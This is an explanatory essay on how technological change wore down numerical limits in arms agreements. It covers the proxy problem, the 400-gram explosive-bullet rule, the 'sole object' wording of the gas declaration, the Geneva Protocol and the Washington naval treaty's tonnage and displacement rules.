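# How Technological Change Eroded Numerical Limits in Arms Agreements, from 1868 to Proposed AI Treaties

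## Numerical limits in arms agreements and the ways around them

Under an arms agreement, states restrict the weapons they develop, build, hold or use. Many of these agreements are treaties, though states have also kept to informal understandings. The Congressional Research Service's catalogue of treaties, *Arms Control and Nonproliferation*, defines arms control broadly as all military cooperation between potential enemies that aims to make war less likely, less violent or less costly to prepare for. *Coming to Terms with Security* (Tulliu and Schmalberger, 2003), a lexicon from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, distinguishes arms control, which constrains what states may field, from disarmament, which reduces or abolishes weapons they already have.

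Many arms agreements set a numerical limit that separates what is allowed, declared or counted from what is not. The limit may apply to the weight of a ship, the range of a missile, the number of launchers or the quantity of a chemical. States have written such limits into agreements since at least the nineteenth century, and legislators now write them into laws on artificial intelligence. But weapons technology usually changes faster than treaties do, and engineers have repeatedly built more dangerous weapons without exceeding the limits.

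### Why negotiators use numbers

States can check each other's compliance with numerical limits because inspectors and satellites can count launchers and measure hulls. They cannot observe intentions, however, and can rarely observe how software works. The defence analysts Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that states have often regulated traits that outsiders can observe and owners find hard to change, even when their main concern was something else.

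Numbers also let governments compare forces, which they do badly when left to their own estimates. Samuel Huntington's *Arms Races* (1958) cites the figures of 1914, when the Germans believed that the French army had 121,000 more men than their own and the French believed that the German army had 134,000 more than theirs, though the two agreed about the strength of third powers. Huntington thought that armed services inevitably overstate what an opponent can do. An agreed and checked figure leaves them less room to do so. It also helps a government defend the agreement to its own officers and legislature, because "we may have as many as they have" is easy to explain.

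States usually want to limit the arms in which others are ahead, as Tulliu and Schmalberger observe, so the choice of what to count is seldom neutral. According to an essay in the strategy magazine War on the Rocks, historians working from declassified documents increasingly find that the United States used limits on the superpowers' arms to promote its own advantages.

A limit can restrict how many items a party may hold, for example by setting a ceiling of 100 missiles, or what each item may be, for example by setting a maximum range for each missile. Specialists call the first kind quantitative and the second qualitative, although both may be numbers. Gessert and Cover (1976), in *Qualitative Constraints on Conventional Armaments*, a study for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued that nobody can fully separate the two. A ceiling on tanks needs a definition of a tank, which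 depends on a judgement about characteristics. A ban on an improvement amounts to a ceiling of zero on items that have it.

### The proxy problem

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the danger the parties care about. Negotiators have used tonnage as a proxy for a warship's fighting power, and legislators use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, as a proxy for what the model can do. The parties limit the proxy, expecting this to limit the danger too.

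A military threat can grow while the number meant to limit it stays the same, as a hypothetical example shows. Two neighbouring states each have a large city 40 kilometres from their common border, and each fears the weight of explosive that the other could land on its city in an hour. They cannot measure that directly, so they agree to hold no more than 100 rocket launchers each, counting only those with a range of 50 kilometres or more. When they sign, a launcher can fire 10 rockets an hour, each carrying 10 kilograms of explosive, so each side can deliver at most 100 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 kilograms an hour. Ten years later, engineers have doubled both the rate of fire and the charge. Inspectors still correctly count 100 launchers on each side, but each side can now deliver up to 100 × 20 × 20 = 40,000 kilograms an hour.

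In general, the danger D equals N × q, where N is the number of counted items and q is the danger each one carries. A limit on N holds D steady only while q stays the same. If q doubles every five years, as in this example, the limit must fall from 100 launchers to 50 after five years and 25 after ten to keep the danger at its original level.

For much of history, weapon quality (q) barely changed. Huntington notes that the sailing ship of 1850 was not fundamentally different from that of 1650, so a count of ships would have meant much the same thing across those two centuries. Industrial technology made quality change much faster. By the 1970s, Gessert and Cover could report a common argument that arms competition had shifted from quantity to quality, because states can afford forces of only limited size while technological improvement has almost no evident limit.

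Not every improvement damages an agreement. Gessert and Cover distinguished improvements that threaten to give one side a decisive advantage, improvements that force the other side to make major changes of its own, and improvements that only increase efficiency. They argued that an improvement's category depends on the existing military balance, not on the technology itself. In the invented case, both neighbours may have improved their launchers in step. The limit then still works if they signed it to stay level with each other, but it has failed if they signed it to protect their cities.

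### Ways past a limit

The improved launchers are a case of a party making a permitted item more powerful while the counted quantity stays the same.

Substitution means moving capability into something the agreement does not count. One neighbour buys 30 bombers, each able to deliver 500 kilograms an hour. This adds 15,000 kilograms an hour to the original 10,000, while the launcher count stays at 100. Tulliu and Schmalberger list this among the standing criticisms of arms limits, because the limits may only redirect an arms race as countries shift their preparations to unregulated areas.

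In boundary building, engineers design an item to fall just inside a less restricted category. A launcher with a range of 49 kilometres does not count as a launcher under the agreement, so a party may build as many as it likes, even though each one can hit a city 40 kilometres from the border. Unlike in substitution, the new item is nearly identical to the restricted one.

All of these engineering workarounds comply with the text, whereas a party that holds 120 launchers and reports 100 has broken the agreement. The remedy for false declarations is better inspection, and the Congressional Research Service notes that monitoring can give early warning of them. Inspection does not help when a party keeps to 100 launchers but makes each one four times as powerful, because there is no discrepancy to find. In practice, workarounds and false declarations can be hard to tell apart. A state may declare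 a range of 49 kilometres for a launcher that reaches 55 with a lighter rocket, and the two sides will then argue over whether that is clever design or a lie.

### Why a conspicuous line holds

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) gave reasons to expect trouble from repeatedly changing a limit as its proxy drifts, whether from 100 to 50 to 25 or to whatever figure the latest calculation gives.

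Schelling's argument starts from ordinary bargaining. There is usually a range of outcomes that both sides would prefer to no agreement, and each side knows this about the other, so neither has a firm reason to insist on any one point in the range. What each will accept depends on what it expects the other to accept, which depends in turn on what the other expects of it. Schelling proposed that these expectations converge on a conspicuous outcome, or focal point, such as a round number, an equal split, a precedent or a river on a map. A salient threshold is a limit of this kind, which parties can recognise and settle on because it stands out. A bargainer who retreats from 60 per cent to 50 can hold firm there, but if he goes to 49, the other side assumes that he will keep conceding.

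Schelling applied this to restraint in war. Enemies can share the rule "no gas" without discussing it, whereas "some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and against whom. He thought the same of nuclear weapons, which come in such a continuous range of sizes and uses that the only natural place to draw a line is at none. He described an exercise in which people separately write down a limit on nuclear weapons and win a prize only if all their answers match. He predicted that people who chose simple, all-or-nothing limits would find others who had chosen the same, while those who chose finely graded limits would find few or none. He did not claim that the exercise would prove which limits last.

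On this account, a line that stands out holds better than one that is accurate but arbitrary. If experts for the two neighbours calculate that 37 launchers would now be the right ceiling, a general who wants 38 can dispute the calculation, since nothing else distinguishes the two numbers. He can then argue for 39 in the same way. He can't use this argument against a total ban. Crossing a ban is also unmistakable, which Schelling considered essential to any stable limit, because both sides know that if the line goes, they may not find another.

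History gives him some support. Lamberth and Scharre's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), an earlier and fuller study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, found that complete bans have generally fared better than rules that permit a weapon in some circumstances and forbid it in others.

There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on salience. Schelling's best evidence concerns people who cannot talk to each other, and he granted that focal points have less force when they can. Treaty negotiators can talk for years and write down any number they choose. The United States and the Soviet Union concluded several treaties with very complicated rules, which CNAS attributes to the fact that only two parties had to agree and that the rules governed peacetime building instead of conduct in battle. Some bans are also less simple than they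 look. The treaties against land mines and cluster munitions forbid use under any circumstances, but their drafters put the exceptions into the definitions of the weapons.

A focal point may also be in the wrong place. Schelling acknowledged that the conspicuous outcome need not be fair and that much depends on who frames the question. His example of a strikingly simple formula was the contribution to the United Nations' post-war relief agency, a flat 1 per cent of gross national product, which he said the United States had favoured. Focal points are not permanent either. He suggested that anyone who wanted to wear down the distinction between nuclear and other weapons could set off nuclear explosives in large earth-moving projects until people grew used to them.

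The most serious objection to applying Schelling's theory to numerical limits is that a number's salience has no connection with the danger. The ceiling of 100 launchers is round, familiar and easy to defend, and those qualities would help keep it in place throughout the decade in which it stopped protecting anyone. The theory explains well why parties stay at a limit, but it doesn't help them decide when to leave it.

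### Ways to repair a limit

The neighbours could limit kilograms of explosive per hour instead of launchers. That would track the danger more closely, but inspectors can count launchers from the air, while they would have to watch test firings to measure explosive per hour. The neighbours could also lower the limit to 25 launchers, which would mean persuading each army to scrap 75. Or they could add a second limit, say 10 kilograms of explosive per rocket. The 100 improved launchers, each firing 20 rockets an hour, could then deliver 20,000 kilograms an hour. This is half of what they could otherwise deliver but still twice the original figure, because the agreement would not limit the rate of fire.

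The remedy for the 49-kilometre launcher is to count shorter-range launchers too, which closes the gap between categories. Unless the new rule covers every range, it creates a lower boundary, and engineers can design launchers with ranges just under it.

Parties can also repair an agreement by setting up a standing review body, which changes the procedure but leaves the rule alone for the time being. Many agreements create what Tulliu and Schmalberger call consultative commissions, where the parties raise doubts about compliance and discuss whether provisions need amendment. If the parties still want the agreement to work, they can use the commission to respond to a new launcher without convening a new conference.

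The parties can also back the number with a broad prohibition, so that an item that slips under the threshold is still illegal if its purpose is forbidden. The neighbours might ban any weapon designed to bombard a city and use the launcher count to check compliance. Lamberth and Scharre describe a purpose-based ban with no numerical limit, the international protocol on blinding lasers. It forbids lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, whatever their power, so a more powerful laser does not make it obsolete. Lamberth and Scharre judge the ban a success so far. The protocol is a fairly easy test, though, because armies give up little when they may still use lasers that dazzle temporarily. A weapon's purpose is also much harder to verify than a count.

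### What else decides whether agreements hold

Arms control depends on more than careful drafting. Lamberth and Scharre argue that it succeeds when it is both desirable and feasible. Desirability depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its perceived horribleness, meaning its cruelty, indiscriminate effects or tendency to destabilise. States have largely given up chemical weapons but kept nuclear ones, which are far more horrible, because nuclear weapons are so much more useful to them. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can comply and verify each other's compliance, and how many of them must take part.

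Compliance can fail by accident. Britain and Germany both held back from bombing cities early in the Second World War, until German aircraft strayed off course in August 1940 and hit central London. On one view, fear of retaliation in kind matters much more than the legal form of an agreement.

This interpretation rests on historical cases, not a statistical test, and it risks circular reasoning, because an analyst may infer that a weapon had little military value from the fact that states gave it up. But it does show a problem that calculations based on proxies omit, which is that when engineers make each counted item more powerful, they also increase its military value. A state may therefore stop wanting the limit just when the limit needs revision.

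Researchers at Uppsala University in Sweden have tried to count what arms agreements provide, using a database that covers agreements since 1817 and codes their contents in detail. The database is described in the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*. At a two-day research event in April 2026, Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight for *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*. At the highest level, an independent body can confirm what states report. At the second, states report on themselves without verification. At the third, they can only raise concerns with one another, and at the lowest there is no oversight.

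The bottom level was the largest, with nearly 40 per cent of the agreements. The 1990s produced 17 new agreements with independent verification, the 2000s none and the 2010s two. One of those two, the New START nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026. Wan and colleagues conclude that verification needs mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability. The tally is consistent with that conclusion but cannot establish it. It also gives every agreement the same weight, so the share of agreements at each level may differ from the share of weapons they cover, and it does not separate numerical limits from other provisions. Still, it qualifies the first argument for using numbers, since a figure that outsiders could check is of limited use where the parties have not arranged for anyone to check it.

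In *Signed but Not Sealed*, a companion study from the same event, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026) examined why states sign agreements and then fail to ratify them. They compared the share of signatories that had not ratified each agreement with the number of verification mechanisms, the presence of compliance and dispute procedures, and whether the agreement had two parties or many. None of these features showed a statistically significant relationship with failure to ratify. If anything, agreements with more verification had slightly fewer failures. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to domestic politics, but they base this explanation on individual cases and earlier literature because their data could not supply it. In the United States, for instance, a treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate, which rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban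 Treaty in 1999. They add that the longer a treaty waits for ratification, the more likely it is that a change of government will undo the conditions that made signature possible. A limit faces the same risk each time the parties revise it, if the amendment needs ratification.

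## The first limits on bullets and poison gas, 1868–1925

The first modern treaty against a particular weapon set its limit by weight. The *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles*, concluded at St Petersburg in December 1868, bound its parties to give up any projectile under 400 grams that was explosive or carried "fulminating or inflammable substances". Nineteen states, most of those then in existence, had joined by the end of 1869.

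### Why 400 grams

In 1863 the Russian army developed a bullet that exploded on hitting something hard, so that a rifleman could blow up an ammunition wagon. An 1867 version also exploded on hitting soft targets, such as men and horses. Tsar Alexander II then proposed an international ban. The usual explanation is his humanity, but *Old Laws, New Bullets* (Trobec, 2026), a study for Finabel, an organisation of European army commanders, adds that the Russians also feared an expensive arms race.

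The declaration's preamble argues on humanitarian grounds that the only legitimate object of war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and that disabling his men is enough to do this. A weapon that needlessly worsens the suffering of disabled men, or makes their death inevitable, goes beyond that object. An ordinary bullet already put a soldier out of the fight, so an explosion inside him gave the attacker no further advantage.

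The Russians at first wanted to ban only bullets that exploded in soft targets, which would have left the others available for use against wagons. But the delegates could not tell the two kinds apart, according to W. Hays Parks, a US Army lawyer who wrote about the declaration in 2006. They therefore banned all explosive bullets, and then needed a way to exempt artillery shells, which could disable many men at once. They used weight as a proxy for whether a projectile was meant for one man or for many, and set the limit at 400 grams. That was the weight of the smallest artillery shell of the time, according to *Exploding Bullets (Rule 78)*, a chapter by Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012) in the Red Cross study of customary law. Trobec calls the figure an arbitrary dividing line. Both descriptions fit, because a rifle bullet weighed a few tens of grams and almost any limit between that and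 400 grams would have separated bullets from shells equally well.

Several governments resisted anything broader. Britain had the smallest army of the great powers and relied on technology to compensate, so its diplomats refused to discuss general limits on new weapons. The Swedish delegation objected that "one cannot prejudge the progress of science". The conference left the general principle in the preamble and added a closing clause that let the parties reach a new understanding whenever someone made a precise proposal in view of scientific improvements in weapons. The drafters thus expected their rule to become outdated. But they scheduled no review and created no body to conduct one, and the parties never changed the figure.

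The promise also applied only in wars between parties, and it lapsed as soon as a non-party joined either side. European armies could still fire explosive bullets at colonial peoples. The historian Scott Keefer, whose work Trobec discusses, takes this as evidence that humanitarian concern was not the main objective.

### How the number lapsed

In the First World War, armies began to fire exploding bullets weighing far less than 400 grams at aircraft. A commission of jurists met at The Hague in 1922 and 1923 and drafted the *Rules concerning the Control of Wireless Telegraphy in Time of War* (1923). Article 18 of the second part, on air warfare, permitted explosive projectiles fired by or against aircraft, even for states that were parties to the 1868 declaration. Governments never adopted the draft as a treaty, but their air forces acted as though it were binding.

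Light automatic cannon followed, typically of 20 millimetres, and after the Second World War armies wanted explosive rounds to use against lightly armoured vehicles. From the Vietnam War onwards, infantry also fired 40-millimetre grenades from hand-held launchers. These weapons filled the gap between the rifle bullet and the artillery shell, where the delegates of 1868 had drawn their line.

These weapons were explosive and weighed less than 400 grams, so the text plainly covered them. States broke the rule openly, and other states, which were buying the same weapons, did not complain. Lamberth and Scharre's test of desirability helps to explain why. An explosive bullet offered little advantage against a man but a large one against an aeroplane, and aeroplanes did not exist in 1868.

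Customary international law consists of what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it, so it can change when states act differently and, as here, nobody protests. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck conclude that this happened to the 1868 rule. Their version drops the weight limit but keeps the purpose: "The anti-personnel use of bullets which explode within the human body is prohibited." The British military manual similarly forbids explosive weapons designed solely for use against people, but allows explosive rounds of 0.5 inch or 20 millimetres against equipment, even if they incidentally wound someone.

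In *The XM25 Individual Semi-Automatic Airburst Weapon System and International Law*, Fry (2013) argues that the 400-gram limit is still legally binding. The XM25 was an American grenade launcher whose 25-millimetre rounds burst in the air near soldiers sheltering behind walls. The makers had not published the weight of a round, so Fry calculated a maximum of about 254 grams, the weight of a solid lead cylinder of the same size, which is well under the limit. He pointed out that the 1868 text covers "any projectile", and he cited the military manuals of eleven states as evidence that those states accept the rule.

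Manuals are only half of the evidence for custom, however, and the practice of Fry's eleven states, which include Britain, points the other way. Fry's argument is stronger when he observes that reports on the weapon emphasized its use against people, since that would matter even under the purpose-based rule. But the lawyer Tom Ruys, whom Trobec cites, thinks custom now forbids only explosive bullets meant for a single enemy, and armies have long used grenades against groups.

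### The dispute over 12.7 mm rounds

The new rule leaves open whether a bullet counts as anti-personnel because of the purpose it was designed for, the target it is fired at or its effect on the person it hits. William Boothby, a specialist in weapons law, argues that the designed purpose should decide, and Trobec agrees.

This question was central to a dispute over a 12.7 mm "multipurpose" round from the Norwegian company Raufoss. The bullet contains an explosive and an incendiary charge and was designed chiefly for use against helicopters and light armoured vehicles. It weighs about 43 grams, roughly a ninth of the 1868 limit. In 1998 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told US officials that in its tests the round had exploded in blocks of soap simulating human tissue. It argued that the declaration prohibited the bullet if there was any chance of it exploding inside a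 person.

Experts from the four manufacturing countries, Norway, Belgium, Switzerland and the United States, met the ICRC in Geneva in March 1999. Parks, who led the US delegation, reports that they agreed a bullet designed to detonate in the body would be illegal and that the 400-gram limit was obsolete. They disputed the ICRC's tests because it had fired into soap, which keeps the shape of a cavity that living tissue would close, and had fired at 100 metres with a bullet meant for ranges of 500 to 1,500. By Parks's account, no bullet exploded at the simulated longer range in a second set of tests in Thun, Switzerland, that September.

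Parks also wrote the legal reviews that cleared the round for American use, so his account represents one side. Even he records that the official Swiss report raised the possibility that six of the eighteen bullets had ignited late, after travelling farther through soap than the thickness of a human body, and that two fired at full velocity had ignited early. A Norwegian defence researcher rejected that interpretation in 2004.

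The argument continued after the tests. In August 2001, Parks told an industry audience that the ICRC had dropped its objections (*Annual Report on International Efforts to Prohibit Military Small Arms*, 2001). Five weeks later, the ICRC submitted a new report, *Ensuring respect for the 1868 St. Petersburg Declaration* (2001), to the states preparing to review the UN convention on certain conventional weapons. At their conference that December, the states mentioned the concern in their final declaration but adopted no new rule (Maresca, *Second Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, 2002). Norway stated there that the round was lawful, and no government contradicted it.

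Under the old rule, weighing the bullet would have settled the matter against the manufacturers. The purpose-based rule suited the weapons armies had, but nobody could apply it without agreeing on the range, the test material and how much a rare malfunction should count. The 2001 report also shows that a lapsed numerical limit can remain useful to campaigners, who had no other explicit treaty ban on exploding bullets to cite.

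### Gas and the words "sole object"

At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, governments considered gas projectiles, which few of them yet had. Parties to the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* agreed not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. The declaration set no numerical limit, but its definition was as precise as the 400-gram limit in the St Petersburg declaration. A weapon was banned only if it was a projectile and spreading gas was its only object. Without the word "sole", the ban might have covered most artillery, since ordinary explosive shells also give off noxious fumes. Like the St Petersburg declaration, this one applied only between parties and lapsed if a non-party entered the war.

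Germany, France and Britain all researched gas before 1914, and both sides used irritants from the start of the First World War. In October 1914 German gunners fired shells containing an irritant and shrapnel balls at Neuve-Chapelle in northern France. The legal defence was that the shell was also meant to wound men with shrapnel, so spreading gas was not its sole object. This reading of the words is hard to fault. The shell is also a clear case of boundary building, because its designers had added the feature that took it out of the prohibited category. The shells had little effect and caused little argument.

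On 22 April 1915 German troops near Ypres in Belgium opened 5,730 cylinders along a six-kilometre front and let the wind carry about 150 tonnes of chlorine towards the French lines. This time the only object was plainly to spread gas. Defenders of the attack relied on the other condition, arguing that a cylinder standing in a trench is not a projectile. The Germans had switched to a means of delivery that the declaration did not cover.

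In the House of Commons on 18 May, a member asked whether any convention forbade gas that did not come from a projectile. Harold Tennant, a junior war minister, conceded that the actual terms covered only projectiles, but added, "Obviously the diffusion of the gases was the object of the prohibition" (Hansard, 1915). Tennant interpreted the text by its purpose, much as later lawyers would interpret the 1868 declaration. Yet the drafters could easily have banned the diffusion of gas by any means, and they had chosen narrower words.

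His side had a better argument in the Hague Regulations on land warfare. Article 23 prohibited poison and weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, however they were delivered. The ICRC's introduction to the gas declaration treats it as one expression of these older customary rules, so a gap in the declaration would not have made gas lawful. A defender of the gas attack at Ypres could reply that diplomats had written the poison rule with wells and arrows in mind. Vec's *Juridification, Politicization, and Circumvention of Law* describes the legal and political debate after the attack, which drew on both the treaties and the centuries-old law on poisoned weapons.

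The debate did not restrain anyone. Britain released gas from its own cylinders at Loos that September. The United States had never joined the declaration, so under the declaration's own terms it stopped binding any of the belligerents no later than 1917, when the Americans entered the war. *Chemical Weapons Use Doctrine in the 20th Century* puts the toll of gas by 1918 at about 100,000 dead and more than a million injured.

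### The 1925 Geneva Protocol

The victors first closed the gap in the Treaty of Versailles, which treated the use of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases and all analogous liquids, materials or devices" as already prohibited. The treaty forbade only Germany to make or import them.

In May 1925 a conference on supervising the international trade in conventional arms opened in Geneva. Senator Theodore Burton, a US delegate, brought up chemical warfare, and the discussion turned to whether governments could control the trade in gas. This was difficult because the chemicals also had peaceful uses, a problem specialists now call the dual-use dilemma. The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, an essay on a blog about chemical weapons, explains that the negotiators had no legal basis for regulating the production of these weapons while no treaty outlawed their use. On 17 June they signed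 a short protocol that outlawed it.

The protocol repeated the Versailles wording almost exactly and extended the ban to bacteriological warfare. It mentioned neither projectiles nor a sole object, so it covered both gas released from open cylinders and shells that mixed gas with shrapnel, which removed both wartime defences. The phrase "analogous liquids, materials or devices" also covered substances that nobody had yet invented. Members of the International Criminal Court used the same phrase in 2010 when they extended the court's list of war crimes in civil wars, as Boothby records.

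Governments have disagreed about whether the protocol's term "other gases" includes irritants such as tear gas, and the United States still sees operational military roles for them, according to Arms Control Law's *From irritant to tear-gas* (2020).

A larger gap was that the parties had banned only the use of gas. They could still develop, produce and stockpile it without inspection. When Britain, France and the Soviet Union joined, they declared, as Lamberth and Scharre note, that the protocol would cease to bind them if another country failed to comply with it. For them, the protocol amounted to a promise not to use gas first, and they kept stocks so that they could retaliate in kind.

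Those stocks may have done much to enforce the protocol, because they made retaliation possible. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by the political scientist James Morrow, who examined violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991 and found that reciprocity was the key to compliance. Nobody has used gas on the scale of the First World War since 1925. But the protocol gave little protection to victims that could not retaliate. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although both countries were parties.

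States did not agree to a worldwide ban on producing and stockpiling chemical weapons until the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Under the convention's general purpose criterion, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder has it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity consistent with that purpose.

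## Warship tonnage and gun limits, 1919–1930

In 1922 the largest naval powers agreed on limits far more detailed than the 400-gram limit of 1868. After the First World War the United States and Japan both planned big new battle fleets, and Britain could no longer afford to outbuild them. Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, called a conference in Washington in November 1921, which France and Italy also attended. He opened it by proposing that the powers stop building capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that carried the heaviest guns, and scrap many of the older ones.

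Under the treaty that the five governments signed on 6 February 1922, the United States gave up 771,000 tons of capital ships, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000, according to Michael Krepon's *Naval Treaties* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012).

### The limits of 1922

Under the treaty text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), no capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun with a calibre, or bore width, above 16 inches. An aircraft carrier could weigh up to 27,000 tons and carry guns of up to 8 inches, though each party could build two carriers of up to 33,000 tons. All other warships could weigh up to 10,000 tons and carry guns of up to 8 inches. The treaty also capped the total tonnage of each party's capital ships and carriers.

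| | Capital ships, total tons | Aircraft carriers, total tons |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The capital-ship totals are multiples of the 35,000-ton ceiling per ship, allowing for fifteen ships of that size each for the United States and Britain, nine for Japan, and five each for France and Italy. Japan's navy had calculated that it needed 70 per cent of the strength of either the American or the British navy to win in the western Pacific. Japan settled for 60 per cent in return for a ban on new bases and fortifications in most of that region, according to *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), a post on the naval history blog Naval Gazing. The parties rated the largest ships they kept at 32,000 to 34,000 tons, slightly below the ceiling, except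 for Britain's 41,200-ton *Hood*.

The treaty counted any warship other than a carrier as a capital ship if it weighed more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun larger than 8 inches. A cruiser of 10,001 tons would therefore have counted toward the same total as battleships, and the parties had agreed, with a few exceptions, to start no new capital ships for ten years.

### What counted as a ton

A ship's displacement is its weight, which equals the weight of the water it pushes aside. It changes with every load of fuel or shells, and navies had measured it in different ways. In January 1922, the conference's naval experts agreed on a standard ton, according to a cable in the Evening Post's *Technical Problems* (1922). Standard displacement was the weight of the ship complete and ready for sea, with its crew, guns, ammunition, food and drinking water, "but without fuel or reserve feed water on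 board". Reserve feed water is spare fresh water for a ship's boilers.

The alternative was to count all of a ship's fuel and stores, or a fixed share of them. The Americans objected because their ships had to cross the Pacific and so needed much more fuel than, for example, Italian ships built for the Mediterranean.

If the rule counts a fraction *f* of the fuel load *F*, a cruiser rated at 10,000 tons has 10,000 − *f* × *F* tons left for hull, engines, guns and armour. That is 10,000 − 1,000*f* tons for a cruiser carrying 1,000 tons of fuel and 10,000 − 3,000*f* tons for one carrying 3,000.

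| Share of fuel counted | Tons left in the short-range cruiser | Tons left in the long-range cruiser |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9,000 | 7,000 |
| Two thirds | 9,333 | 8,000 |
| Half | 9,500 | 8,500 |
| None | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The parties chose a rule that did not count fuel, so two designers could each use the full 10,000 tons for the ship itself. If one cruiser weighed 11,000 tons fully fuelled and the other 13,000, and both burned fuel at the same rate, the second could steam three times as far. The parties had in effect left range unlimited.

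This did not put the two on equal terms, because the long-range ship needs a bigger hull to hold its fuel and more engine power to move the extra weight at the same speed, and both count toward the limit. *Treaty Cruisers* (1931), an article in the journal of the U.S. Naval Institute, a naval officers' society, estimated that the United States needed cruisers of 9,000 tons or more where Britain could manage with 6,500, solely because Britain had fuelling bases along the main trade routes. The same treaty stopped the Americans from adding bases in the western Pacific.

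The new measure also made ships look smaller. In a parliamentary answer printed in Hansard as *Washington Standard Tonnage*, the First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister in charge of the navy, gave ships' tonnage under both systems. The battleship *Nelson* was 34,600 tons by the old British method and 33,500 by the Washington one, and the cruiser *Suffolk* was 11,200 and 10,000. Ships completed before the treaty kept their old ratings, so the Admiralty's published list gave standard displacement only for newer vessels (Hansard, 1929). As a result, the list's tonnages for old and new cruisers were not directly comparable.

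Ammunition counted towards the tonnage limit, but the drafters did not specify how much. Commander Bellairs, a member of parliament, pressed the Admiralty on this in January 1931. It replied that the Royal Navy counted its "usual standard number of rounds" for each gun (Hansard, 1931). It said it did not know whether other navies used the same number, how many days' food and water they counted, or how much weight they allowed for each sailor. The Royal Navy allowed 320 pounds a man.

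A navy could therefore lower a ship's rated tonnage by declaring a small peacetime load of shells and leaving space for more. Suppose a cruiser has eight guns and magazines that hold 150 rounds for each, but the navy counts only 100. If each round weighs 350 pounds, the omitted rounds weigh 8 × 50 × 350 = 140,000 pounds, or about 62 tons, well under 1 per cent of the ship's weight.

The evidence that navies did this is thin. A reader's comment below the Naval Gazing post alleges that the United States relabelled half of the ammunition storage in one class of cruisers as emergency reserves, but cites no document. The blog's author replied, also without a source, that navies kept the side tanks meant to absorb a torpedo's explosion dry most of the time to avoid counting the liquid.

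### Lighter ships

Designers saved much more weight on the ship's structure and machinery. Because the tonnage rating covered the whole ship, they could use each ton saved for guns or armour.

In most ships of the 1920s, shipyards joined steel plates by overlapping them and driving rivets through the overlap. Welding joins plates edge to edge, which removes the weight of the overlap and the rivets. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Special Characteristics Ersatz Preussen* (1929), a technical analysis of a new German warship, put the possible saving at 800 tons in the hull and machinery of a 10,000-ton vessel, including the saving from replacing heavy castings with welded parts. Using stronger steel and removing metal that carried little load could save another 500 to 600 tons. If these savings do not overlap, they total 1,300 to 1,400 tons, so a designer could fit into a 10,000-ton ship roughly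 what had previously needed 11,300 tons. Halving the engine power saved another 1,000 tons but reduced speed.

Navies adopted weight-saving methods unevenly. The naval architect and historian D. K. Brown, in *Early Welding for the Royal Navy*, found that British yards used no welding in warships during the 1920s, which surprised him because the treaty had made weight so important. They relied on high-tensile steel and aluminium, neither of which could be welded reliably at the time. Brown blames conservative shipbuilders, rules about which trade could do which job, and the depression. According to an undated press report, *Show New Cruisers Well Protected* (Utah Digital Newspapers), the US Navy paid bonuses to builders who saved weight on its first cruisers under the treaty, and the yards used aluminium and far more welding than before.

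By the 1930s people in the trade could see that the limits encouraged welding. U.S. Naval Institute's *Welding Versus Riveting New Construction* (1937) called the value that the treaties gave to saving weight "a powerful influence" on the spread of welding, and asked whether navies should keep favouring it now that the treaties were ending. The weight savings that builders reported in that decade varied widely. Britain built two nearly identical minesweepers in 1936, one welded and the other mostly riveted, and Brown gives the saving as 10 per cent. Japan saved about 15 per cent on the hull of a depot ship. Welding about 65 per cent of the structure of the aircraft carrier *Ark Royal* saved about 500 tons, which was half the weight of its armament but only about 2 per cent of its designed 22,000 tons.

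The new methods had risks. The Japanese cruiser *Mogami*, which had an almost entirely welded hull, cracked during its trials and again in a typhoon in September 1935. The yard had to strip off all the outer plating and rivet on new plates amidships.

Designers also saved weight by leaving out armour. An American drawing of November 1923, the Naval Historical Center's *Light Cruiser ... "Sketch A"*, shows a 620-foot, 34-knot ship with twelve 8-inch guns and no armour except light plating on the conning tower, from which the captain would direct a battle. Even this design was too heavy and expensive. The first eight American cruisers built under the limit had so little armour that senior officers called them "tinclads".

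The decks could have been thicker. The Utah report adds that each of the eight cruisers turned out to be about 1,000 tons under the limit. Designers could only estimate a ship's final weight, and they had kept a wide margin for fear of breaking the treaty. The Navy could not use the spare 8,000 tons for more 8-inch-gun cruisers, because a later treaty had by then limited it to eighteen of them. The report left open whether the tonnage could be used for cruisers with 6-inch guns. The last ten ships of the type got much thicker decks.

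### Why every navy built to 10,000 tons

Naval Gazing traces the 10,000-ton cruiser limit to Britain's Hawkins class, built to a 1915 design of 9,750 tons. Britain would not accept a limit that ruled out its newest cruisers. By the standard measure, the design came to about 9,000 tons, but additions during construction and service had brought the four ships to between 9,770 and 9,996 tons by the time of the parliamentary answer in Hansard, leaving the largest four tons under the limit.

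The conference failed to agree on a total for cruisers because Britain believed it needed 70 to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan would accept. The negotiators also set no limit on the number of destroyers or submarines.

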